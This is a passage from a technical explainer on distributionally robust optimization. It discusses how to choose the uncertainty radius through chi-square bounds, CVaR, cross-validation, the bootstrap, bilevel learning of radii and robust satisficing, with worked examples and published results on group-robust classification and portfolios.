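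| Minimum share α | Radius from Hashimoto and colleagues | Smallest sufficient radius | Smallest share that the larger radius covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16 | 4 | 5.9% |
| 0.05 | 361 | 19 | 0.28% |

In the halved convention, the radii are 8 and 2 for α = 0.2, and 180.5 and 9.5 for α = 0.05. Hashimoto and colleagues define the divergence without the factor of ½, but the constant in their worst-case loss formula fits the halved version. Using that constant doubles the radius from 16 to 32 for α = 0.2 and from 361 to 722 for α = 0.05, so the bound is looser but still valid.

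A larger radius lets a smaller set of examples dominate training. At a radius of 361, all the weight can fall on 0.28% of the data, which is fewer than three examples in a dataset of 1,000. Such a radius worsens the problem with mislabelled examples described earlier.

Capping each example's weight at 1/α times its nominal value gives the same protection with a tighter bound on the worst group's loss. The worst-case loss is then CVaR, the average loss over the worst fraction α of the data. *Contextures* (2025) and *Alpha and Prejudice* (2024) both prove that CVaR lies between the worst group's loss and the chi-square value at the radius of Hashimoto and colleagues. Suppose a model gets 10% of all examples wrong, and all the errors fall in a group that makes up 20% of the data. The group's error rate and CVaR with α = 0.2 are both 50%, while the chi-square value is 70% at a radius of 4 and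 100% at 16.

*Fairness in Survival Analysis with Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) points out that the minimum-share rule also protects any combination of groups whose total share is at least α. Two groups of 3% each are too small to be protected individually at α = 0.05, but their combined average loss is protected. The uncertainty set also includes arbitrary collections of difficult examples, so training may concentrate on hard cases from a group that does well on average.

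Hashimoto and colleagues tested DRO on an autocomplete system for tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. They used ratings from crowd workers to simulate users staying or leaving over time. DRO raised the minority group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale and its retention from 0.70 to 0.85, with slight falls for the majority. The result supports training without group labels, but the experiment didn't compare different values of α.

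If the groups are labelled and the uncertainty set reweights whole groups, a chi-square radius of 1/α − 1 is just large enough to put all the weight on a group that makes up a share α of the data. Setting α to the smallest group's share therefore allows every weighting of the groups, which is the same as using the full simplex. Choosing a smaller radius for intermediate protection requires an assumption about how far the group shares will move.

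### What a confidence level is for

Gotoh and colleagues object that users pick levels such as 95% by convention, without considering the data or the objective. They see no reason such a level should give good performance on new data, and cite examples in which it led to high costs. Lam's experiment supports part of this objection. With 20 categories, "95%" could mean 95% confidence about the whole distribution or about one expected loss, and the first requires a radius nearly eight times as large.

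A guarantee and a low average loss serve different purposes. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn call the guaranteed loss a "certificate" and the probability that it holds its "reliability". An electricity company that must set aside money for next year's costs may need a figure its costs are unlikely to exceed, even if another plan would cost less on average. The confidence level then expresses how often the company can accept being wrong.

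This justifies a confidence level only when somebody will use the certificate. Even a reliable bound can be too high to inform any decision, as coverage bounds often are in high dimensions. A user who wants to balance average loss against sensitivity has to compare the two directly, and a 95% confidence level has no special role in that comparison. The certificate also depends on new data coming from the same distribution as the sample.

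### Sampling error and real change

Sampling error is the difference between the training data and the distribution they were drawn from. Real change is the difference between that distribution and the one the model is used on. More data reduce sampling error but not real change, because even a perfect description of last year's patients doesn't determine who will arrive next year.

Suppose a group makes up 5% of the training data, and the user expects that its share could rise to 20%. For two groups, moving one group's share from q to p takes a chi-square radius of

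(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)),

which is 0.47 here. Covering the sampling error in the share with 95% probability takes a radius of only 0.0038 for 1,000 examples, which allows the share to rise to 6.4%. With 100,000 examples the radius is 0.000038 and the limit is 5.1%. The radius for the expected change remains 0.47 at every sample size. Hashimoto and colleagues make the same distinction when they contrast their fixed radius with earlier ones that shrink in proportion to 1/n.

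A radius that shrinks as the sample grows gradually removes protection against real changes in the data distribution. A team that retrains on a growing dataset with a radius of ρ/n will end up with almost ordinary training, even if its mix of users is changing quickly.

A user who needs protection against both sampling error and distribution shift can add the two radii if the distance obeys the triangle inequality, as Wasserstein and l1 distances do. In the one-dimensional mean example, if the distribution could also move by 0.3, the total radius is 0.496 for 100 samples, 0.320 for 10,000 and 0.302 for a million. More data reduces only the radius for sampling error, so the total stays above 0.3. Chi-square and KL divergences don't obey the triangle inequality, so adding their radii can give a set that is too small.

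The model can also change the population it is trained on. Hashimoto and colleagues describe a cycle in which users who get poor predictions leave, their share of the next training set falls, and the retrained model serves them even worse. If a group's share falls below α, the guarantee no longer covers it. They prove that the share stays above α if the worst-case loss is low enough in every round and enough new users from the group keep arriving, but note that this condition is hard to check in practice.

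The sample size gives no information about how much real change the radius should allow for. Differences between past years or between hospitals could provide an estimate. The minimum share α can instead be a policy choice about the smallest group for which the service guarantees performance.

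## Can the radius be chosen from held-out data or from the trade-off itself?

Users commonly choose a radius by training a model at each of several radii and comparing the models on held-out data, meaning examples not used in training. Selecting for low average loss tends to favour a radius near zero, while selecting for low worst-group loss tends to favour a large one. A user who wants a radius in between has to decide how much extra average loss to accept for a lower worst-group loss.

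### Grid search, cross-validation and the bootstrap

A basic grid search has five steps:

1. Divide the data into training, validation and test sets.
2. List some candidate radii, such as 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4.
3. Train one model at each radius.
4. Score every model on the validation set and keep the radius with the best score.
5. Measure the chosen model on the test set, which had no influence on the choice.

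Cross-validation makes better use of a small dataset. The user divides the data into, say, five parts. For each radius, the user trains a model on four parts and scores it on the fifth, repeating this until every part has been used once for validation. The radius's score is the average over the five rounds. Comparing five radii takes 25 training runs, plus a final run on all the data at the chosen radius.

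The bootstrap simulates collecting new datasets. In the version that Gotoh and colleagues use, the computer draws n points at random, with replacement, from the n original ones, so some points appear several times and about 37% don't appear at all. It finds the robust decision for this resampled dataset at each radius, then calculates the mean and variance of that decision's reward on the original data. Averaging over many repetitions estimates how each radius would perform on new data. The variance estimate also includes the variation in mean reward between repetitions.

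### What the criterion favours

In the earlier example with two groups, the average loss is 0.09 + r² and group B's loss is (0.9 − r)², until the losses become equal at r = 0.4. With unlimited validation data, selecting for average loss therefore gives r = 0 and selecting for the worst group gives r = 0.4 or more, so neither criterion selects a radius between 0 and 0.4.

An intermediate criterion would be the highest average loss possible if B's share rose from 10% to at most 30%. The best training radius is then 0.2, which matches that shift. The user still chooses a radius, but as part of the validation criterion. Shen and colleagues mention that validation could use a limited set of group weights instead of the full simplex, though their own experiments use the full simplex.

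With a finite sample, a small radius sometimes, but not always, does better on average than a radius of zero. Gotoh and colleagues tested this on portfolios of ten industry indices, using 50 months of returns from 1968 to 1972. The bootstrap estimate of mean utility was highest when δ, the strength of robustness, was zero, so a user who considered only the mean would have chosen no robustness.

*Distributionally Robust Model Predictive Control for Virtual Power Plants* compares the revenue earned with radii of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 2 in a simulated Oslo neighbourhood over two 30-day periods. Small radii raised revenue by up to 0.8%, and larger ones reduced it. The paper recommends choosing the radius by cross-validation or by backtesting on historical data. If revenue is the only criterion, either method would probably select a small radius, because neither would count steadier revenue or protection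 against an unusual month.

### How noisy is worst-group accuracy?

Selecting for the worst group avoids this bias towards small radii, but often relies on very few examples. Suppose the group has 50 validation examples and a model classifies 80% of them correctly. The standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) = 0.057,

or 5.7 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 69% to 91%. Reducing the standard error to one point would take 1,600 examples.

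Testing two models on the same 50 examples makes the comparison more precise only if they mostly make the same errors. If they disagree on ten examples, the standard error of the difference is still about six percentage points, which is larger than the effect of many changes in radius.

A search over many settings also tends to select one whose validation score is too high by chance. If 16 settings were equally good and their measurement errors were independent, the best validation score would be about ten points too high on average. Scoring all the settings on the same examples makes their errors more alike and the bias smaller. A separate test set gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen model's accuracy, but it can't improve the choice.

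### Learning the radii on validation data

Shen and colleagues replace grid search with a bilevel method, which nests one optimisation problem inside another. The lower level trains the network's last layer on the training data, and the upper level adjusts the robustness settings to reduce the worst group's loss on the validation data.

The lower level uses a hierarchical set like that of Jo and colleagues, with a radius εⱼ for movement within each group. It penalises the group weights by η/2 times their squared distance from equal weights, instead of setting a limit on them, so a larger η means less robustness. For the four workers with losses of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 1.2, η = 4 gives weights of 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.40, while η = 1 gives 0, 0, 0.2 and 0.8.

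The algorithm updates everything together, because solving the lower level again after every change in η would be slow. It penalises the gap between the highest loss that any group weights could produce with the current last layer and the lowest loss that any last layer could achieve against the current group weights. This gap is zero only when the layer and the weights are both optimal. A single training run can therefore adjust η and all the radii as continuous values.

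The upper level also trains the rest of the network, called the encoder, on the validation data. The upper level's objective includes the worst group's loss but not the average loss, so nothing in the method limits how far average accuracy can fall.

#### What the error bound says

Shen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the model's true worst-group loss exceeds that of any chosen reference model by at most the sum of three kinds of error:

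- Sampling error, which shrinks with the square root of the smallest group's size in the training and validation data.
- The best available compromise between bias and instability. Stronger penalties bias the model but make it depend less on individual training examples.
- A charge for tuning, which grows with the square root of the number of tuned settings and shrinks with the square root of the smallest validation group's size.

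The statistical error from tuning the radii grows only slowly as the search becomes finer, so continuous tuning adds about as much error as a dense grid. But a small validation group remains a problem even when the radii are learned, because halving this error still takes four times as many examples from that group.

The constants are also too large for the bound to be useful as a numerical guarantee. With 172 validation examples in the smallest group, the term for tuning alone is more than three times the largest possible loss. The theorem assumes that the training, validation and future data within a group all come from the same distribution, which isn't true in the experiments below.

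#### Results on three datasets

The experiments change the data within the smallest groups as well as the group proportions. CMNIST contains coloured handwritten digits, and the images in one minority group are rotated by 90 degrees in the validation and test data. In CelebA, as described earlier, blond men wear glasses only in the test data. CivilComments contains online comments that the model must classify as toxic or not. Its smallest group is toxic comments that mention Black people. None of these comments also mention white people in the training data, but all of them do in the test data.

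Each cell gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy with its spread over three runs, in percent.

| Method | CMNIST | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 72.7, 71.3 ± 1.3 | 92.7, 59.2 ± 0.1 | 87.8, 34.8 ± 6.0 |
| Hierarchical set, grid search | 76.3, 72.7 ± 0.2 | 91.4, 72.4 ± 3.0 | 88.0, 40.8 ± 3.1 |
| Bilevel, radii fixed at zero | 74.8, 73.9 ± 0.9 | 90.1, 77.0 ± 4.3 | 79.1, 57.9 ± 5.1 |
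| Bilevel, η = 0, grid search for radius | 73.9, 72.3 ± 2.1 | 90.7, 82.5 ± 2.0 | 80.0, 54.7 ± 2.3 |
| Bilevel, grid search for η and radius | 75.0, 73.7 ± 0.7 | 90.4, 82.1 ± 2.5 | 78.0, 57.9 ± 6.5 |
| Bilevel, learns η and one shared radius | 76.4, 74.0 ± 0.3 | 89.2, 81.8 ± 3.5 | 78.5, 59.5 ± 3.5 |
| Bilevel, learns η and a radius for each group | 76.9, 74.2 ± 0.3 | 90.1, 82.8 ± 3.1 | 78.5, 57.4 ± 2.0 |

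On CelebA, the method with a radius for each group raised worst-group accuracy from group DRO's 59.2% to 82.8%, while average accuracy fell from 92.7% to 90.1%. It therefore lost 0.11 points of average accuracy for each point of worst-group accuracy gained. On CivilComments, the best variant raised worst-group accuracy from 34.8% to 59.5%, but average accuracy fell from 87.8% to 78.5%, a loss of 0.38 points for each point gained. Both measures rose on CMNIST.

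Learning the radius was not clearly more accurate than searching for it. On CelebA, the learned radius reached 82.8%, while grid search within the same bilevel method reached 82.5% and 82.1%. These differences are much smaller than the spread between runs. The smallest group also has only 116 test images, so sampling alone gives its accuracy a standard error of about 3.5 points.

With the within-group radii fixed at zero, the bilevel method still achieves most of its improvement over group DRO, about three quarters on CelebA and more than 90% on CivilComments. Learning η doesn't explain the improvement either, at least on CelebA, where setting η = 0 and choosing the radius by grid search did about as well as the full method.

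A more likely explanation is that the encoder learns from group-labelled validation data, which the other methods use only to choose settings. Shen and colleagues left out the version of DFR that retrains on validation data, citing fair access to group labels. Including it, or giving group DRO the same extra training data, would have better tested what the learned settings contribute.

Results from a variant for data with few group labels support the same conclusion. When Shen and colleagues trained it to learn within-group radii on CMNIST, all the radii fell to zero, whatever their starting values. Without within-group radii, the variant scored 68.2% on the worst group of CivilComments and 83.6% on average, better on both measures than every bilevel model in the table.

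The clearest advantage of learning the settings with the bilevel method is that it takes one run, although that run can be long. On CMNIST it took 6,674 seconds, nearly the same as a grid of 16 settings with the earlier hierarchical method, which would take about 6,500 seconds at 405 seconds per run. On CivilComments the bilevel method would take about 40% as long as the grid. On CelebA it took 129 seconds, compared with about 14 hours for the grid.

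### Radii that vary with circumstances

A fixed radius may be too large in calm periods and too small in turbulent ones. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Guo, 2026) trains a neural network to predict a new radius each day for a portfolio of 20 US stocks. Another network forecasts seven scenarios for the next day's returns, and the uncertainty set is a Wasserstein ball around them. A larger radius spreads the money more evenly across the stocks.

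The training loss pushes the radius towards the 90th percentile of the forecast error in similar market conditions. It increases by 0.9 for each unit by which the error exceeds the radius and by 0.1 for each unit by which the radius exceeds the error. Guo adds a penalty for large radii and a term for the portfolio's actual results.

| Portfolio | Average radius | Annual return | Average loss on the worst 5% of days |
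|---|---|---|---|
| Equal holdings | – | 6.9% | 2.18% |
| Fixed radius, chosen on validation data | 35.4 | 27.5% | 2.66% |
| Predicted radius | 24.3 | 26.3% | 2.64% |

The predicted radius was on average about a third smaller than the fixed one, and it gave a slightly lower return and a slightly smaller loss on bad days. A smaller radius is not a benefit in itself, so these results give little reason to prefer the predicted radius. The test also covers only 515 trading days, too few to tell whether such small differences are real in volatile markets.

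Without the loss term that ties the radius to forecast errors, the radius collapsed to 1 and the portfolio lost 10.6% a year. Removing the loss term for actual results changed almost nothing. The network therefore learned its radius mainly from the size of past errors, although the user still chose the 90% coverage target. In the test, the radius covered only 75.5% of the errors, and Guo suggests a separate calibration step for users who need 90%.

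### Choosing from the frontier

A user can plot each radius's average performance against its sensitivity and choose a point on the resulting frontier, rather than give each radius a single score. Gotoh and colleagues do this with the bootstrap estimates of mean and variance. When robustness is slight, the variance falls roughly in proportion to δ, while the mean changes much less. The user can therefore find a worthwhile reduction in variance that selection by the mean alone would miss.

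In the portfolio example, the variance fell quickly up to about δ = 5. Beyond that, each further reduction in variance lowered mean utility by more. Gotoh and colleagues consider a value between 2 and 5 reasonable. Coverage rules would have led to far more robustness, with δ = 30, 31 and 33 at confidence levels of 90%, 95% and 99%, and δ = 23 even at 20%.

They then tested the portfolios on three later 50-month periods. As the bootstrap had predicted, mean utility and variance both fell as δ rose. The portfolios based on standard confidence levels had low variance but substantially lower mean utility.

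The bootstrap frontier is useful as long as it has the right shape. Even if it doubled every change in the mean and the variance, the user would still choose the same δ. In a simulated stock-ordering problem, its shape was closer to the true frontier's with 50 past demands than with 10, so the method is less reliable for very small samples.

A frontier shows how much the average loss rises for each unit of worst-case improvement at each radius, but it doesn't determine which radius to use. In the two-group example, a small increase in the radius r raises the average loss by r/(0.9 − r) for each unit by which it lowers B's loss. This rate is 0.13 at r = 0.1, 0.29 at 0.2 and 0.50 at 0.3. A user willing to accept up to 0.5 units of extra average loss for each unit of improvement in B would choose r = 0.3.

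Gotoh and colleagues write that there is no "correct" radius, since the choice depends on the decision maker and the application. Choosing the radius at a bend in the trade-off curve still requires judgement, because where the bend appears can depend on the scale of the axes.

One advantage of sensitivity over validation accuracy as a measure of protection is that the user can estimate it without examples from the changed distribution. But it accounts only for changes that the chosen uncertainty set allows.

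### Fixing an acceptable average loss

Robust satisficing starts with the performance the user is willing to give up. *The Analytics of Robust Satisficing* (2022) traces the idea to Herbert Simon, who argued in the 1950s that people often look for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. In the version by Long, Sim and Zhou (2023), in *Robust Satisficing*, the user sets a target τ for the expected loss, somewhat above the lowest achievable on the data. The method then finds the decision with the smallest number k ≥ 0 such that, for every distribution Q,

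expected loss under Q ≤ τ + k × (distance from Q to the nominal distribution).

The distance is zero at the nominal distribution, so the average loss there can't exceed the target τ. The number k, called the fragility, limits how quickly the loss can rise above the target as the distribution moves away from the nominal one. The condition has no radius because it covers every distribution and allows a higher loss for those further away.

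In the two-group example, ordinary training has an average loss of 0.09. Suppose the user accepts a target loss of 0.13 and measures distance by the probability that moves between groups. The method gives w = 0.3, the same model as DRO with a radius of 0.2. B's loss falls from 0.81 to 0.49. The fragility is 0.4, so moving 10% of the probability to B raises the expected loss to at most 0.04 above the target.

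Some writers apply the target to the *worst-case* result instead, and Gotoh and colleagues describe a rule that selects the largest radius at which that result still meets the target. With a limit of 0.13 on the guaranteed loss, the radius in this example is only 0.054, and B's loss is 0.72 instead of 0.49. Anyone who sets a target therefore needs to know whether it limits the average loss or the guaranteed loss.

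The match between a target of 0.13 and a radius of 0.2 illustrates a more general result. Zhao, Jiang and Qi (2026), in *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making*, note that DRO and satisficing can, under suitable conditions, produce the same family of solutions. They prove a similar result for uncertainty sets built from past forecast errors, when the problem is convex and the uncertainty affects only the objective. The fragility then equals the rate at which the guaranteed loss rises with the radius. The fragility also equals this rate in the two-group example, where it is 0.8 − 2r = 0.4 at r = 0.2.

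Zhao and colleagues also calculate how fast the guaranteed loss rises as the set covers a larger share of future forecast errors. This rate is the fragility divided by the density of past errors at the current radius. If few past errors lie near that radius, covering another one percent of errors requires a much larger set, so the guaranteed loss rises steeply.

*Statistical Properties of Robust Satisficing* (2024) shows that if the target is a fixed percentage above the lowest achievable loss, the chosen decision's true expected loss lies between that lowest loss and the target once the sample is large enough. This result concerns sampling error, so the loss could still exceed the target if the population changes.

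Some studies report that satisficing performs better than fixing a radius. Long and colleagues found this on new data in a portfolio problem and a production-planning problem. *Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) cites further experiments on well-known datasets, in which satisficing generally did better when cross-validation chose both the target and the size of the competing uncertainty set. Where the two methods produce the same family of solutions, any advantage must come from choosing a better solution within that family. A target chosen by cross-validation is also a tuned setting, so it no longer represents what the user will accept.

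Users of group-robust classification can apply the same idea to an ordinary grid search. They set a minimum average accuracy and, among the models that meet it, choose the one with the best worst-group accuracy. With a minimum of 96%, they would choose the Waterbirds model with 96.6% average and 84.6% worst-group accuracy from the three compared earlier. With a minimum of 93%, they would choose the one with 93.7% average and 90.5% worst-group accuracy.

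Average accuracy is measured on the whole validation set, so checking whether a model meets the minimum is easy. With the nearly 20,000 validation images in CelebA, an average accuracy of 90% has a standard error of 0.2 points. But comparing the models that meet the minimum still depends on the few examples in the smallest group.

The minimum is a value judgement, like the radius, but its units are ones that people without technical training can discuss. If the results on CivilComments were validation scores, a minimum average accuracy of 85% would rule out every bilevel model in the table, and the highest worst-group accuracy among the remaining models would be 40.8%. Lowering the minimum to 78% would raise that to 59.5% but add about 950 errors in every 10,000 comments.
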